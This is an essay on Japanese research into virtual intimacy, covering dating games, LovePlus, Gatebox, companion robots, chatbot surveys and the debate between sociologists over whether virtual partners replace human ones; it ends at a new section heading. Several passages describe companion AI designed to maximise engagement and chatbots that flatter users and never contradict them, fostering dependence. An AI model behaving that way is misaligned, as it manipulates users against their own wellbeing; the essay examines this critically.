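# What research on virtual intimacy in Japan suggests about engagement-optimized AI companions

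## Virtual partners in Japan, from dating games to chatbots

Virtual intimacy is a relationship with a fictional character, virtual performer or device that a person feels to be close or romantic. Companies in Japan have sold products that encourage it since the 1980s. The first were computer games in which the player courts a drawn character. Later products included animated pop singers, a "bride" projected in a glass capsule, robots with body heat and, most recently, chatbots. The anthropologists, sociologists and psychologists who study the customers hold roughly three views. Some think that virtual partners replace human ones. Others think that loving a character can be part of a good life. A third group thinks the harm comes from how companies sell intimacy, regardless of how one judges the love itself.

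The dispute is less confined to Japan now that AI companions have spread. These are conversational AI systems that people use, or companies sell, as a friend, partner or confidant. Their makers often benefit when customers stay longer. That was true of only some of the older Japanese products, so it helps to know what each product does and how it makes money.

### Dating simulations

A dating simulation is a game in which the player courts a character, usually through written scenes and choices. The anthropologist Galbraith, in *Bishōjo Games* (2011), describes the kind made for men, which dates from 1982 and peaked in the late 1990s. These games are technically simple. The screen shows a still background and, when the player's character meets a girl, a hand-drawn figure who changes pose as text scrolls past. The player occasionally chooses between options, and these choices lead to one of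 several endings, often with erotic pictures along the way. In some games the first choice comes after an hour, and the whole story has fewer than ten. Players replay the games to see the other branches. Each game cost 7,000 to 10,000 yen, paid once. Galbraith put the number of devoted buyers of erotic computer games, of which this is the most popular type, at 200,000 to 300,000, mostly men.

The women's equivalent, the otome ("maiden") game, reached a large audience through smartphones. *No sad endings for Japan's virtual romance fans* (Nishimura-Poupee, 2017) reported a market of about 15 billion yen a year (135 million dollars) and some 15 million downloads for one series, *Ikemen*, or "handsome guys". The stories still ran on multiple-choice scripts, but players now read them in daily instalments. *Love for a handsome man requires a lot of friends* (Giard, 2024), based on four years of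 fieldwork among designers and players, describes games in which a woman picks her man and reads five free episodes a day, while the maker earns money from items that players buy along the way. She also has to befriend other players, because their daily gifts help her unlock later chapters. Giard's players call their favourite character their *oshi*, a word Japanese fans use for whichever performer or character they support, often with money.

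### How LovePlus works

Konami released *LovePlus* for the Nintendo DS, a handheld console, on 3 September 2009, at 5,800 yen. The player takes the role of a boy who has just changed high schools and meets three girls: Manaka at the tennis club, Rinko in the library and Nene at his part-time job. He progresses through "friend mode" until one of the girls declares her love. Most dating simulations would end there, but *LovePlus* then opens a "lover mode" with no ending, which Japan Game Awards' *LOVEPLUS* describes with the words "There is no end to their love."

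From then on the game follows the console's clock, so Christmas in the game falls on the real Christmas. The player earns points, uses them to ask his girlfriend out, sets a day and an hour, and keeps the date in real time. A magazine piece, Metropolis' *Loveplus* (2010), reported that she phones him between dates and sends texts at various points in the day. Her hairstyle, clothes and personality change to suit his preferences, according to the Japan Media Arts Festival's *13th Entertainment Division Jury Selections*. Siliconera's preview, *Experience Virtual Love 24/7 With Love Plus*, lists length of play, the hour and the season among the things that trigger events.

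She also makes demands. Galbraith describes "touch events", which arrive without warning and have to be answered wherever the player is. He strokes the screen with a stylus at the speed and pressure that this particular girl likes, and if it goes well, the scene may end in a kiss. Players usually wore headphones for this. Time magazine noted in 2015 that the girl may snap at a player who walks out of a conversation.

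Wish fulfilment seems to explain only part of the appeal. The photographer Loulou d'Aki, who spent time with players for the *Time* piece, said that such relationships have no friction. But Taisuke Endo, a player devoted to Rinko, told Metropolis that he liked the real-time section "because it even includes things that make you annoyed and bothered". The two accounts are compatible if one separates annoyance from the risk of losing the relationship, since the girl interrupts and sulks but Konami promises that the love will last.

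The Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized virtual pet of the 1990s that died when its owner neglected it, was a precursor of this design. The anthropologist Anne Allison coined the term "techno-intimacy" for the bond an owner forms with such a machine through regular interaction and occasional demands that the owner cannot put off. Galbraith applies the term to *LovePlus*. It seems to fit, because the game's cartoon pictures and scripted lines make realism an unlikely basis for the attachment. He adds that nobody he describes believed the console was a person with a soul.

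By June 2010 the game had sold more than 200,000 copies. Konami was paid when a player bought it, but earned nothing more from continued play unless he also bought a sequel or merchandise. Ten years later the company tried *LovePlus Every*, a free phone game with small in-app purchases, which closed 10 months after launch (PocketGamer.biz, *Konami's LovePlus Every to shut down 10 months after launch*). The owner of a 2009 cartridge can still play it, but players of the free version lost access to their virtual girlfriends when Konami ended the service.

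### Idols, a hologram and robots

A virtual idol is a performer who appears as an animated character, with either a voice synthesized by software or a hidden person playing the part. The best known, Hatsune Miku, has a synthesized voice. Crypton Future Media released her in 2007 as a singing program for home musicians. Their songs made her famous, and concerts and merchandise followed. Most fans have a parasocial relationship with an idol, which is a one-sided bond with a performer or character who does not know them. Some go much further, such as Akihiko Kondo, who held a public wedding with Miku in 2018.

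*LovePlus* already fits that definition imperfectly. Endo said that Rinko "can be into me, not just some guy in an anime". She does not know him, but the software has his name and timetable. A chatbot fits the definition even less well, because it responds to what each user has just typed.

Gatebox, a Tokyo company, made a glass capsule, commonly called a hologram display, with a small projected character inside. It released a limited edition in 2016 and later a mass-production model, whose launch SoraNews24 covered in *At half the price and with much more functionality than before* (2018). The character, Azuma Hikari, sends her owner messages while he is at work and greets him when he comes home. Daniel White and Patrick Galbraith reported in Anthropology News in 2019 that the device cost 150,000 yen (about 1,300 dollars) plus 1,500 yen a month, a charge the company called a "cohabitation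 fee". They also quoted the company's description of Hikari as an "ideal bride".

The early Hikari followed scripted rules, and in 2023 the company connected the same virtual bride to ChatGPT, as a Taiwanese technology site reported in *虛擬管家「Gatebox」以募資方式提供ChatGPT升級版*. Owners of the newest model, Gatebox3, can bring in their own character and set its personality, voice and movements, according to Washinmura's *Character Summoning Display "Gatebox3" for Living with Your Favorite Characters* (2026). Washinmura's *Character Summoning Display "Gatebox3" Achieves 45 Million Yen in 24 Hours* (2026) reports that buyers committed 45 million yen in the first 24 hours of the advance sale in April 2026, nine times the target.

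Companion robots mostly leave out romance, but owners still become attached to them. Sony's robot dog AIBO went on sale in 1999, and White and Galbraith describe owners who dressed their dogs and later held Buddhist funerals for them. A current example is LOVOT, a home robot with touch sensors and a surface close to body temperature. Its maker, GROOVE X, says it "stirs your instinct to love". Owners buy the robot and then pay for a monthly plan, which includes software the robot needs to function, according to GROOVE X's terms of service, *LOVOT月額サービス利用規約③*. GROOVE X also warns in a 2024 leaflet, *チャージスタンドをLOVOT 3.0でご使用いただく場合*, that a LOVOT will stop moving if it has no internet connection for 30 days or more, because the company can no longer confirm the contract. The robot moves again once the owner reconnects and restarts it.

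### Chatbots, and what counts as engagement optimization

Conversational AI composes its replies instead of retrieving them as a dating simulation does. One Japanese product built for companionship is Cotomo, a voice app for small talk from the startup Starley. The Japan Times reported in 2025 that Cotomo had reached a million installs, that some users talked to it for up to five hours a day, and that Starley charged extra for some voices by professional actors. Starley had also made Cotomo sound younger and less clever after users complained that a very smart voice was hard to chat with.

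Elsewhere, subscriptions are the usual arrangement. Sacra's market-research note *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat* estimates that Character.AI, an American service for talking to invented characters, earned most of its revenue from a plan at 9.99 dollars a month and some from early advertising. General assistants such as ChatGPT settled on a free tier and a plan at around 20 dollars a month. The Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) finds that their makers now charge by use for heavy work such as programming but keep light chat free or cheap. Someone who confides in ChatGPT is therefore still likely to pay a flat fee or nothing.

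Engagement optimization means designing or training a product to increase use, return visits or spending. The term describes the makers' aims and methods, so long hours of use do not establish it. For example, the city of Hachioji, west of Tokyo, ran a listening chatbot for residents in early 2025 and capped each conversation at 15 turns to prevent dependence. At the end, the bot referred the user to a human advice service. Sessions still averaged about 63 minutes, *The Japan Times* reported, though that is over four minutes a turn, so some of it may be time when the page was merely left open.

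The makers of the phone games that Giard studied update player rankings constantly and launch a new romantic "event" every two weeks, with rewards that vanish when it closes. Those features have little purpose except to bring the player back. It is less clear whether Cotomo is designed to increase use. Five hours a day is heavy use, and a friendlier voice probably adds to it, but a company might make the voice friendlier simply to improve the conversation. Settling this would require knowing which metrics Starley uses when it decides what to keep. GROOVE X is more open about its metrics. It counts active contracts and advertises ["high retention rates"](GROOVE X).

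How a company charges also affects which kind of engagement it wants. A one-off sale gives it no direct reason to care how long customers keep playing. If it sells paid items, each return visit is another chance to sell, and if it sells advertising, its revenue grows with the time users spend. Under a flat subscription, more conversation brings in no extra revenue but uses more computing power. Sacra notes that Character.AI's costs rise directly with engagement. The ideal subscriber may therefore be someone who talks moderately but can't bring themselves to cancel.

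### Loneliness, isolation and wellbeing

Loneliness, social isolation and wellbeing are distinct, though arguments about these products often conflate them. Loneliness is the distress of having less connection than one wants. Social isolation is having few contacts, whether or not one minds. Wellbeing is broader. In a study of AI companions, researchers at Chiba University (2026) measured it as life satisfaction, happiness, purpose and meaning in life.

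Loneliness and social isolation can change independently. In the Cabinet Office's *National Survey for Ascertaining People's Loneliness and Social Isolation (2024)* (2025), a postal survey with 10,876 valid responses, 9.0% of people who lived alone felt lonely often or always, compared with 3.4% of those who lived with someone. Living alone is only a rough proxy for isolation, but these figures suggest that isolation raises the risk of loneliness and that most people who live alone are not constantly lonely. Similarly, an AI companion could make someone's evenings less lonely while their circle of friends keeps shrinking.

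### How many people feel attached to a chatbot

In June 2025, the advertising company Dentsu surveyed 1,000 people aged 12 to 69 who used conversational AI at least once a week, and reported the results in a press release, *「対話型AI」に感情を共有できる人は64.9%「親友」「母」に並ぶ“第3の仲間”に* (2025). Of these users, 64.9% said they could readily share their feelings with the AI, about as many as said so of a best friend (64.6%) or their mother (62.7%). 67.6% felt attached to it. Of those who felt attached, 26.2% had given the AI a name, and the share was 39.8% among those in their twenties.

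Both headline numbers include everyone who answered "somewhat". The Japanese word for attachment, *aichaku*, also covers fondness for an old bag or a home town, and these users most often wanted information (46.6%) and ideas (42.8%) from the AI, so the survey does not measure how many people have romances with one. It also does not represent the Japanese public, because the sample left out people who had tried a chatbot and stopped using it. Dentsu's screening of 40,000 people found that 20.7% used one weekly, which would mean that roughly 14% of the age group feel attached to their AI and under 4% have named it. The number of weekly users has probably grown since. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *個人におけるAI利用*, a chapter of its 2026 white paper, reports that 58.8% of people have used generative AI at some point, up from 26.7% a year earlier.

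Dentsu has a commercial interest in these results because it sells marketing and promotes its own AI strategy. In a later survey, Dentsu (2025) asked AI users whether they had bought something on an AI's recommendation, and 26.3% had. This doesn't invalidate its numbers, but a check from a body with nothing to sell is useful. The government's Consumer Commission's *生成ＡＩ利用者の利用実態に関するアンケート結果* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 1,442 generative AI users. The Commission asked the chatbot users among them to rank the people or things they found easiest to consult. About 11% put AI first, which placed it fourth, behind a spouse or partner (36%) and friends and mothers (16% each). Much of the difference from Dentsu's result must come from the question format, since Dentsu let people select the chatbot, a friend and their mother together, while the Commission made people rank them.

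## The view that virtual partners replace human ones

Pessimists about virtual intimacy think that a character or chatbot takes a place in someone's life that another person would otherwise fill. The best-known of them in Japan is Masahiro Yamada, a family sociologist at Chuo University who coined the term "parasite single" for an unmarried adult living with their parents. His argument begins with the cost of marriage and has less to do with technology than one might expect.

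### Marriage as a financial risk

In October 2022 Yamada gave a talk titled *恋愛結婚の衰退* ("The Decline of Love Marriage") to a Cabinet Office policy forum. He said marriage has two sides, joining someone you love and setting up a household that has to support itself. When most young men could expect a steady job, one marriage could usually do both. Once men's incomes became less secure, the two sides came into conflict, because people may love someone they can't afford to marry.

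Yamada thinks that Europeans and Americans tend to put love first and can try other arrangements such as living together. In Japan people put the household's finances first. Few couples cohabit, and single people generally stay with their parents, so accepting a poor match may lower the standard of living they would keep by turning it down. They also worry about raising children in worse conditions than they had themselves.

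This caution also affects dating. Women who expect to marry the man they go out with consider his income from the start, and men with insecure jobs expect rejection and give up. Women come to see a relationship that won't lead to marriage as a waste of time, and men come to see it as a waste of money. Yamada adds that men have begun to judge women's earnings in the same way. He mentions a young person whose mother had forbidden them to date anyone with a student loan.

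People who give up on dating still want affection, romance and sex. Yamada says they get these from several sources, which he calls "diversified investment", a term borrowed from finance. A man might get intimacy from his parents, a pet or the woman who runs his local bar, romantic feeling from an idol or an anime character, and sexual satisfaction from pornography. For Yamada's argument to work, the combination only has to be good enough that looking for a girlfriend no longer seems worth the expense and the risk of being turned down. In an earlier paper on pets, he suggested that people who want intimacy but don't feel it with other people choose animals instead.

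Generative AI fits this argument because one chatbot can supply both the intimacy and the romance. Yamada commented in 2026 that generative AI behaves as if it shared the user's hobbies and values, so users readily feel understood. He expected more people to enjoy romances with AI because these are comfortable and cost little. The point about cost holds for a free or flat-rate chatbot, but it is weaker for a Gatebox and weaker still for a fan who spends heavily on an oshi.

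### A comfortable decline

Yamada worries more about society than about the individual user. Two weeks after the forum, he gave a lecture at Surugadai University, published as *格差社会のこれから* ("The Future of the Unequal Society", 2023). He said that poor people in premodern societies could hope for a better life after death, and that people in postwar Japan could hope for a better life within a few years because wages were rising for nearly everyone. People who now have neither hope, he said, turn to virtual worlds. Games give them "pseudo-work", in which effort earns a reward, and pets, idols and hostess bars give them a "pseudo-family", in which they matter to somebody.

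Yamada argues that decades of stagnant pay brought Japan no riots, and crime fell, because enough people found satisfaction elsewhere. He describes a country declining "happily" and compares it with the late Edo period, in the early nineteenth century, when townspeople with no prospect of rising in society became absorbed in kabuki actors and courtesans. A virtual partner could therefore make each user content and still be bad for society, because contented people neither marry nor demand the jobs that would let them marry.

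Yamada did not condemn virtual partners. He said that intimacy of this kind may no longer deserve the prefix "pseudo", and he ended by asking the audience whether virtual culture was a rescue. Hiroko Watanabe, a discussant at the event, noted that he had avoided a definite answer, but she took his answer to be no. As remedies, he proposed secure work for people outside the privileged core of regular employees, and enough economic independence for women and men to choose partners without considering their pay. If this pessimistic view is right, a law against AI girlfriends would not address the underlying economic problems.

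### The evidence Yamada offers

The forum talk cited a 2010 Cabinet Office survey that asked 10,000 members of an online panel, aged 20 to 39, whether they ever fell in love with characters in the media. Among men, 14.6% of those who had never had a girlfriend said yes, compared with 5.3% of those who were married. The figures for women were 30.2% and 13.5%. We would expect these differences if characters stood in for partners.

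The results for unmarried people who have dated fit the replacement view less well. Unmarried men who had a girlfriend at the time answered yes about as often (7.5%) as those who had only had one in the past (8.0%), and for women the figures were 18.0% and 18.1%. If people turned to characters because they lacked a partner, those without a current partner should have answered yes noticeably more often. The main difference seems to be between people who have never dated and everyone else, and these groups may also differ in age, shyness or other ways.

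A 2017 survey by a research institute of the insurer Meiji Yasuda raises a different difficulty for this view. It asked whether people regarded pets, celebrities, fictional characters, hostess or host clubs, or the sex industry as objects of romance. Among men in their early thirties, 30.8% of the unmarried and 28.4% of the married chose at least one. The gap was wider for characters alone, at 13.8% and 5.8%. Yamada acknowledges the married men and says that husbands and wives in Japan also look outside the marriage for romance. That is plausible, but it changes the claim, because a husband who adores an idol already has a human partner, even if he may be neglecting her.

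### The 2026 survey of 8,200 people

Yamada's survey on generative AI covered 8,200 people aged 20 to 59. Of those who had used AI for personal purposes, 2.6% often thought they were in love with it, 6.6% sometimes did and 7.5% rarely did, for a total of 16.7%, or one in six. The Yomiuri Shimbun, a national newspaper, reported the survey on 5 May 2026, and Asia Business Daily's *My Ideal Type Who Says What I Want to Hear* relayed the figures.

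The Korean newspaper's headline changed this to "17% of Japanese". 每日经济新闻's *32岁女子与AI“男友”在日本举行婚礼！专家警告* (2026), a Chinese report relaying a state television item, described the figure as nearly 17% of the respondents. Both changed the base, which was people who had used AI for personal purposes and excludes those who had never used AI or had used it only at work.

According to the communications ministry's 2026 white paper, 52.2% of people aged 20 and over had used generative AI for any purpose. If the same was true of Yamada's sample, 16.7% of users would be roughly 9% of the whole sample, and less after excluding those who used it only for work. The 52.2% figure is probably too high for the older respondents. In an interview poll reported in Jiji Press' *1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family* (2026), 56.2% of people in their thirties used generative AI, but only 27.4% of those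 in their fifties did.

The answers also vary widely in strength. Nearly half of the 16.7% said they rarely thought they were in love, which might mean a stray thought after one unusually kind reply. The "often" group, who come closest to having a virtual partner, would be little more than 1% of everybody by the same arithmetic. The corrected number is hardly reassuring, since it could still mean several hundred thousand people in a country the size of Japan, but they would be a small minority.

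Yamada also found that 51% felt more at ease talking to AI than to people, while 48% disagreed. This finding may matter more for his argument than the figures on love, because the argument depends on people finding AI easier company than humans, which they can do without romance.

None of these figures shows that AI replaced a human partner. A person who says they are in love with a chatbot may have stopped dating because of it. They may also have stopped years before, or be married, like the woman in her forties in the Chinese report who has a family and talks to her "AI husband" for up to 12 hours a day. People in all three situations would give Yamada the same answer. To tell them apart, researchers would have to follow people from before they started using a chatbot, or assign the experience at random. The psychologist Mayu Koike's experiments with virtual romance are closer to the second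 approach.

### A partner who makes no demands

Yamada's users choose sensibly given their circumstances, and they remain able to love another person. A second pessimistic argument is that the virtual partner changes them. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes this argument most clearly in *Alone Together* (2011). Turkle argues that depending on a robot feels safe, but that people who get used to such undemanding company may find other people overwhelming. Depending on a person risks rejection, and one can't come to know somebody deeply without accepting that risk.

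On this view, virtual partners replace human ones because they leave people less able to live with another person. Doing so takes patience, some tolerance of being contradicted and the ability to make up after a quarrel, and people lose these without practice. An agreeable chatbot provides the pleasant part of a relationship but none of the practice. A woman who has used one for a year finds that an ordinary boyfriend, who is sometimes tired and sometimes disagrees with her, compares badly with it. She is also worse at dealing with him than she used to be, so she goes back to the chatbot.

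If Yamada is right, secure jobs and better pay should bring many people back to dating. Turkle's argument implies that some of them will then find they can't bear it, and that the harm will also reach people who were never short of money or partners.

Similar concerns have appeared in Japan since chatbots spread. In *AIは孤独を癒やす「特効薬」か、それとも「麻薬」か？* (2025), Tasuku Kashiwamura, a researcher at the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, asks whether AI is a wonder drug for loneliness or a narcotic. He says companions that read the context and never contradict the user might draw people away from real relationships. The Japan News columnist Makoto Mitsui describes concern about dependence on flattering AI in *AI, Initially a Tool, is Evolving into a Partner* (2026).

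Ryoko Fukuzawa, of the same institute as Kashiwamura, writes in *悩みごとの相談相手は、人間よりAI？* (2026) that people who ran out of soy sauce once borrowed some from a neighbour, and now go to a convenience store. They still get the soy sauce, but they don't form a relationship with a neighbour who might help with something else. Fukuzawa observes that surveys around the world ask whether people have someone to consult in order to find out whether they have supportive ties. A chatbot can give advice without being such a tie. On this account, people could lose ties without losing any skills, because they would stop having reasons to call on each other.

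*LovePlus* is a problem for Turkle's argument as she states it, because the girlfriends' demands were part of the game's appeal. The argument still holds if it is more specific about what virtual partners lack. Rinko has no interests of her own that could seriously conflict with the player's, and she can't leave. Uki Yura, the pseudonym of a 41-year-old woman who married a ChatGPT character, made her ideal man a little jealous as well as devoted, according to Asia Business Daily. A user who can set the amount of jealousy gets some of the experience of a demanding partner without the obligations. This is useful to a company that profits from return visits, since a partner who complains a little may bring people back more reliably than one who is only pleasant.

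The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that the user would otherwise be practising intimacy with people. Fukuzawa reports that about half of unmarried men have nobody to talk to about their worries. A man in that position gets no practice at intimacy with or without a chatbot, so it isn't obvious what he would lose by using one.

### Which came first

The most direct reply to both arguments is that people may turn to virtual partners because they already lack human ones. Uki gave up on marriage at 33 and discovered ChatGPT seven years later. Pinugu's column *The collapse of relationship skills* opens with a 32-year-old woman who married a ChatGPT character. Pinugu writes that the woman had gone to ChatGPT for comfort after a painful breakup. Sara Megan Kay, an American who calls her chatbot her husband, told Axios for *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026)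 that most people who choose AI companionship know what they are getting into. "We're lonely, not stupid," she said. She had spent years trying to get what she needed from the people around her before she tried the app.

Such cases count against the crude claim that chatbots lure people out of relationships they would otherwise have had. They do less damage to Yamada, who puts the loss of hope first and the virtual partner second. His position can be restated as a claim about what happens next. Someone gives up on dating at 33, and at 36 their circumstances improve or a colleague shows an interest. Ten years ago loneliness might have pushed them to respond. If an AI companion has made the evenings pleasant, they may let it pass. On this reading the companion doesn't make people single, but it keeps some of them single for longer, and neither Uki's story nor Kay's can rule that out. (Kay's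 knowing what she chose doesn't settle it either, since people can knowingly start habits that they later find hard to stop.)

Being single and loving a character may also go together without either causing the other. A man on short-term contracts may be unattractive to women who are looking for a husband and, for the same reason, spend his evenings at home with cheap entertainment. Someone who works long hours in a secure job might have no time for dates but still have ten minutes for a character on the train. Giard leans towards an economic explanation in *Artificial Love in Japan* (2025), attributing the growth of the market in imaginary love to a recession that forces more people into celibacy.

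Yamada lists the same pressures among his own causes, so he can accept most of this, but he can't count all single people who love a character as evidence of replacement. Declining interest in marriage also gives his view little support. *35 Pct of Young Unmarrieds in Japan Have No Wish to Marry* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports on a 2026 government survey in which more than half of the unmarried respondents put leisure and hobbies ahead of marriage. That category could include AI companions, but it also covers hobbies that have nothing to do with virtual partners.

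## The view that loving a character can be part of a good life

Toru Honda, a novelist and critic, agrees with Yamada that money largely decides who finds a partner in Japan, but he thinks that if dating is a market in which most people lose, it is reasonable to leave. He doesn't think someone who leaves it for an anime character has settled for second best. Honda writes partly from experience, as an otaku, a devoted fan of anime, manga and games. Academics have defended virtual intimacy on other grounds. Patrick Galbraith thinks critics misunderstand what players enjoy. The sociologist Yuu Matsuura thinks that some people are simply attracted to characters, and that the pressure to want a human being harms them.

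### Honda's case against "love capitalism"

"Love capitalism" (*ren'ai shihonshugi*) is Honda's name for a dating culture that measures people by what they earn and spend. In a 2007 interview, translated in *I may not be popular, but I live on* (Frogkun, 2016), Honda traced it to the economic boom of the late 1980s. He said male students learned from magazines and television dramas that they needed a car to get a date, and then money for ski trips and hotels. He compared real life to a dating simulation in which advertising agencies and the media set the rules, and income, education and looks all count towards the score.

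Honda objects above all to what happens to people who can't find love. Love had become something like a religion, he said, so these people decided that their lives had no worth. He had come close to deciding the same about his own life. As a teenager he dropped out of high school, where he had never fitted in, and shut himself in his room with anime. He told the interviewer that he might well have killed himself, but he would think, "I can't die until I've seen the last episode."

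Fans use the word *moe* for a rush of feeling towards a character. *Moe* (Galbraith, 2009) explains that Honda defined it in a 2005 book as "imaginary love". Honda argues that a character gives a fan something to believe in outside himself, and so supports him much as a family or partner would. A man who loves a character can also stop playing the role of successful provider. He can look after her, or enjoy cute things, without worrying about how he is judged. Galbraith says in Metropolis' *The Love Behind Anime* that Honda married a character from a computer game.

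Honda disliked *Densha Otoko* ("Train Man"), a hit film and television drama of 2005 in which an otaku protects a woman from a drunk on a train and then reforms himself to win her. Many viewers took it as a sympathetic portrait of otaku, but Honda considered the hero a traitor because he earned love by giving up being an otaku.

In an interview with the scholar Henry Jenkins, *In Defense of Moe* (2015), Galbraith recalls how Honda responded to a mass murder in Akihabara, Tokyo's district for anime and electronics. A young man who felt like a failure, with no friends or hope of a girlfriend, had killed seven people. Honda wrote that his own life had been much like the killer's, except that he had had anime to hold on to. He wished he could have told the man to take it easy and wait for things to improve. Galbraith calls this "a politics of survival". It is a more modest position than Honda's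 slogans suggest, since it requires only that a character can keep someone going through a bad period.

Honda's followers are also a partial counterexample to Yamada's view that people with satisfying fantasies stop making demands on society. In June 2007 a group called the Revolutionary Moe Alliance joined a march through Akihabara, with men dressed as female characters and women as male ones. These fans were contented and still protested, but they wanted the authorities to leave fans and their costumes alone, while Yamada had in mind demands for secure jobs.

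### Two objections to Honda

Galbraith acknowledges that some of the men who share Honda's complaint reduce women to their interest in money, and he remembers signs in Akihabara announcing that real otaku are not aroused by "three-dimensional women". He considers it sexist for a man to need to reject women to reform himself. But Honda's argument doesn't seem to depend on this resentment. Women who play otome games could equally say that the dating market serves them badly, and a character can comfort a person who blames nobody.

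The other objection is that character love is a business too. Galbraith cites a 2005 estimate that valued the yearly market for *moe* anime, manga and games at 888 million dollars. He thinks this hardly matters, because Honda's point is that a relationship with a character is preferable to one with a person. It matters more than he allows, because Honda also complained that love had come to depend on spending, and a fan who must keep paying to keep his partner is in much the same position. Honda's defence therefore fits a game bought once, or a character whom a fan mostly imagines, better than a companion that charges for affection.

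### What LovePlus players enjoy

Galbraith begins his reading of *LovePlus* by rejecting the idea that technology and humanity are opposed. He draws on the anthropologist Tom Boellstorff, who did fieldwork in the online world Second Life. Boellstorff argues that people have always experienced life through culture and imagination, so a virtual relationship is a new version of something ordinary.

Anne Allison's idea of techno-intimacy explains how the attachment forms. Allison argues that caring for a Tamagotchi makes it seem alive, more than its looks do. The owner becomes attached by acting as its caregiver. If the same is true of *LovePlus*, the player gives attention as well as receiving it, which complicates Turkle's picture of a partner who asks for nothing. Galbraith goes further and says that the touch scenes require empathy, but this seems too strong, since the skill involved is learning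 how fast to move a stylus.

The relationship also had a public side. Players took their consoles on dates, sprayed them with women's perfume and insisted on reservations for two at resorts. They could link two consoles so that their girlfriends chatted, usually about the men, who listened and talked to each other. Galbraith compares this with Hirofumi Katsuno's research on amateur robot builders, who believed that a robot's heart emerged from the time they spent with it in private and from showing it to other people. These players were hardly isolated, though Galbraith doesn't say how many behaved this way.

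Emily Taylor, who has also written about dating simulations, reads them as male fantasies of control, in which women have no needs of their own. Galbraith, drawing on the philosopher Hiroki Azuma, replies that players can do little to change the story, that a whole genre exists to make them cry, and that they often identify with the girl more than with the nearly faceless hero. This is a good answer to the claim that control is the whole appeal, but it doesn't show whether the games teach anyone to live with a partner who has needs. Galbraith also did not measure whether players became happier or lonelier.

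### Fictosexuality

Honda's argument would be much weaker if dating became cheap and fair, but a defence based on fictosexuality would not. The word means sexual or romantic attraction to fictional characters, and some people who are attracted only to characters use it to name their identity. It dates from a 2005 post on a forum for asexual people, by someone who had sexual fantasies but did not want sex in real life. Japanese speakers were using it online by about 2017, and it spread in 2020 after a web article about a woman who had "married" a character.

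Matsuura has interviewed fictosexual people and thinks this publicity gave a misleading impression. Some of them don't want a wedding or any relationship with a character. They may, for instance, enjoy erotic drawings without imagining themselves in the scene. Matsuura sees the focus on marriage as a sign of how strongly society assumes that everyone wants to be in a couple.

Matsuura mainly criticizes "human-oriented sexualism" (*taijin seiai chūshin shugi*), the assumption that normal desire is for living people. Because of this assumption, others may treat fictosexual people as sick or immature, or may insist that desire for a drawn woman is just desire for women. The second response, though it sounds kinder, denies that their desire is distinctive and leaves them without words for what they feel. Matsuura's interviewees described pressures much like those that asexual people face.

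If Matsuura is right, researchers who found in a survey that fictosexual adults were more depressed than married ones would need to be careful about blaming the attachment to a character. Part of the difference might come from how relatives, colleagues and strangers online treat fictosexual people, and removing the character would not help with that. Interviews can show that such treatment hurts, but not how much of any difference it explains.

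The argument also covers fewer people than surveys of character love might suggest. Reuters' *AI romance blooms as Japan woman weds virtual partner of her dreams* (2025) cites a study by the Japanese Association for Sexual Education, in which 22% of middle school girls reported "fictoromantic" inclinations in 2023, up from 16.6% in 2017. A thirteen-year-old with a crush on an anime character may well date a classmate two years later. Matsuura's claim matters most for people whose attraction is lasting and exclusive, and these figures don't show how many such people there are.

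### Akihiko Kondo and Hatsune Miku

Akihiko Kondo, a school administrator born in 1983, is the best-known person in Japan to call himself fictosexual. Aoki and Kimura (2021), in *Sexuality and Affection in the Time of Technological Innovation*, pieced together his story from interviews, his blog and his social media accounts. He began falling in love with manga and anime characters in junior high school. As a teenager he also liked real girls, who rejected him, and before he left high school he decided not to marry a woman.

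Two female colleagues bullied Kondo at work, one in her fifties and the other a year older than he was. He stopped sleeping properly, lost his appetite and thought about suicide. He hoped that the younger woman, a temporary employee, would leave at the end of the financial year, but she stayed. An online friend and a counsellor persuaded him to take leave.

Kondo recovered slowly. He became a fan of Hatsune Miku, and in 2008 he heard her song "Miracle Paint" and could not stop crying. He played it again and again until he felt healed. He credits Miku with getting him through this period and back to work. Over time, he fell in love with her.

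Ten years later he could talk to Miku, in a limited way, through a hologram capsule made by the company Gatebox. Gatebox had offered unofficial marriage certificates, for which 3,708 people applied, and Kondo received his in November 2017. He bought the capsule in March 2018 and held the wedding on 4 November that year, at a cost of 2 million yen. There were 39 guests, a number that can be read "mi-ku" in Japanese. His mother and sister refused to come, though his mother later gave him money as a wedding present.

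Kondo said he held a ceremony so that other people would celebrate a love that had lasted a decade and society would accept those who love characters. Some pupils at his school congratulated him, and strangers wrote that he had encouraged them, but he also received death threats. In 2023 he founded an association to support fictosexual people. After Gatebox ended its Miku service, he used dolls to continue the relationship, and at the end of 2025 he told Reuters that he was still happily married.

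Kondo's recovery began ten years before he had a hologram of Miku, though the hologram is often central to how the story is told. The Miku who helped him was a voice in songs written by hobbyists. His case is good evidence that a character can comfort someone in serious trouble, but because she could not answer him, it is poor evidence about devices that talk. During the same period he also had a counsellor's advice and a supportive friend, and his leave took him away from the women who bullied him. Kondo may be right that Miku made the difference, but we can't know whether he would have recovered without her.

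### Knowing that the partner is fictional

Kondo said that the capsule gave only programmed replies and that Miku had no mind of her own, although he hoped technology might one day give her one. He also knew that many people had created her and that others loved their own versions of her. One of Galbraith's interviewees, a 28-year-old engineer, was at a critical moment in a dating simulation when he noticed his reflection in the screen and became uncomfortably aware of how far he was from the girl's world. The psychiatrist Tamaki Saitō argues that fans like these desire fiction as fiction and keep it apart from everyday life.

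Other owners give different answers. Aoki and Kimura also surveyed 12 owners of love dolls, which are life-sized sex dolls, and 39 owners of Robohon, a phone in the shape of a small robot. Seven of the doll owners believed their doll had a heart or soul. Fifteen of the Robohon owners said theirs was alive or had a heart, 11 said it did not, and nine said it looked alive.

The respondents came from a Twitter page and a Facebook group for enthusiasts, so the shares are weak evidence about owners in general. It is also hard to know what a "yes" meant. Four of the 15 said the robot was alive from their own point of view, and one person who said "no" added that it would feel alive if it broke. An owner who thinks of a robot's heart as Katsuno's builders do may be describing the relationship without believing anything about what goes on inside the machine.

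Whether a user understands that the character is fictional matters because the defence of virtual intimacy relies heavily on choice. A man who enjoys a character as a character has chosen a fiction. But if he thinks his companion suffers while he is away, he may stay up late or keep paying to spare its feelings. That choice rests on a mistaken assumption, so respect for his preferences is a weaker reason to leave him alone. Many users are probably somewhere in between, and would tell a researcher during the day that the companion doesn't suffer but feel less sure late at night.

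### Yurina Noguchi and Klaus

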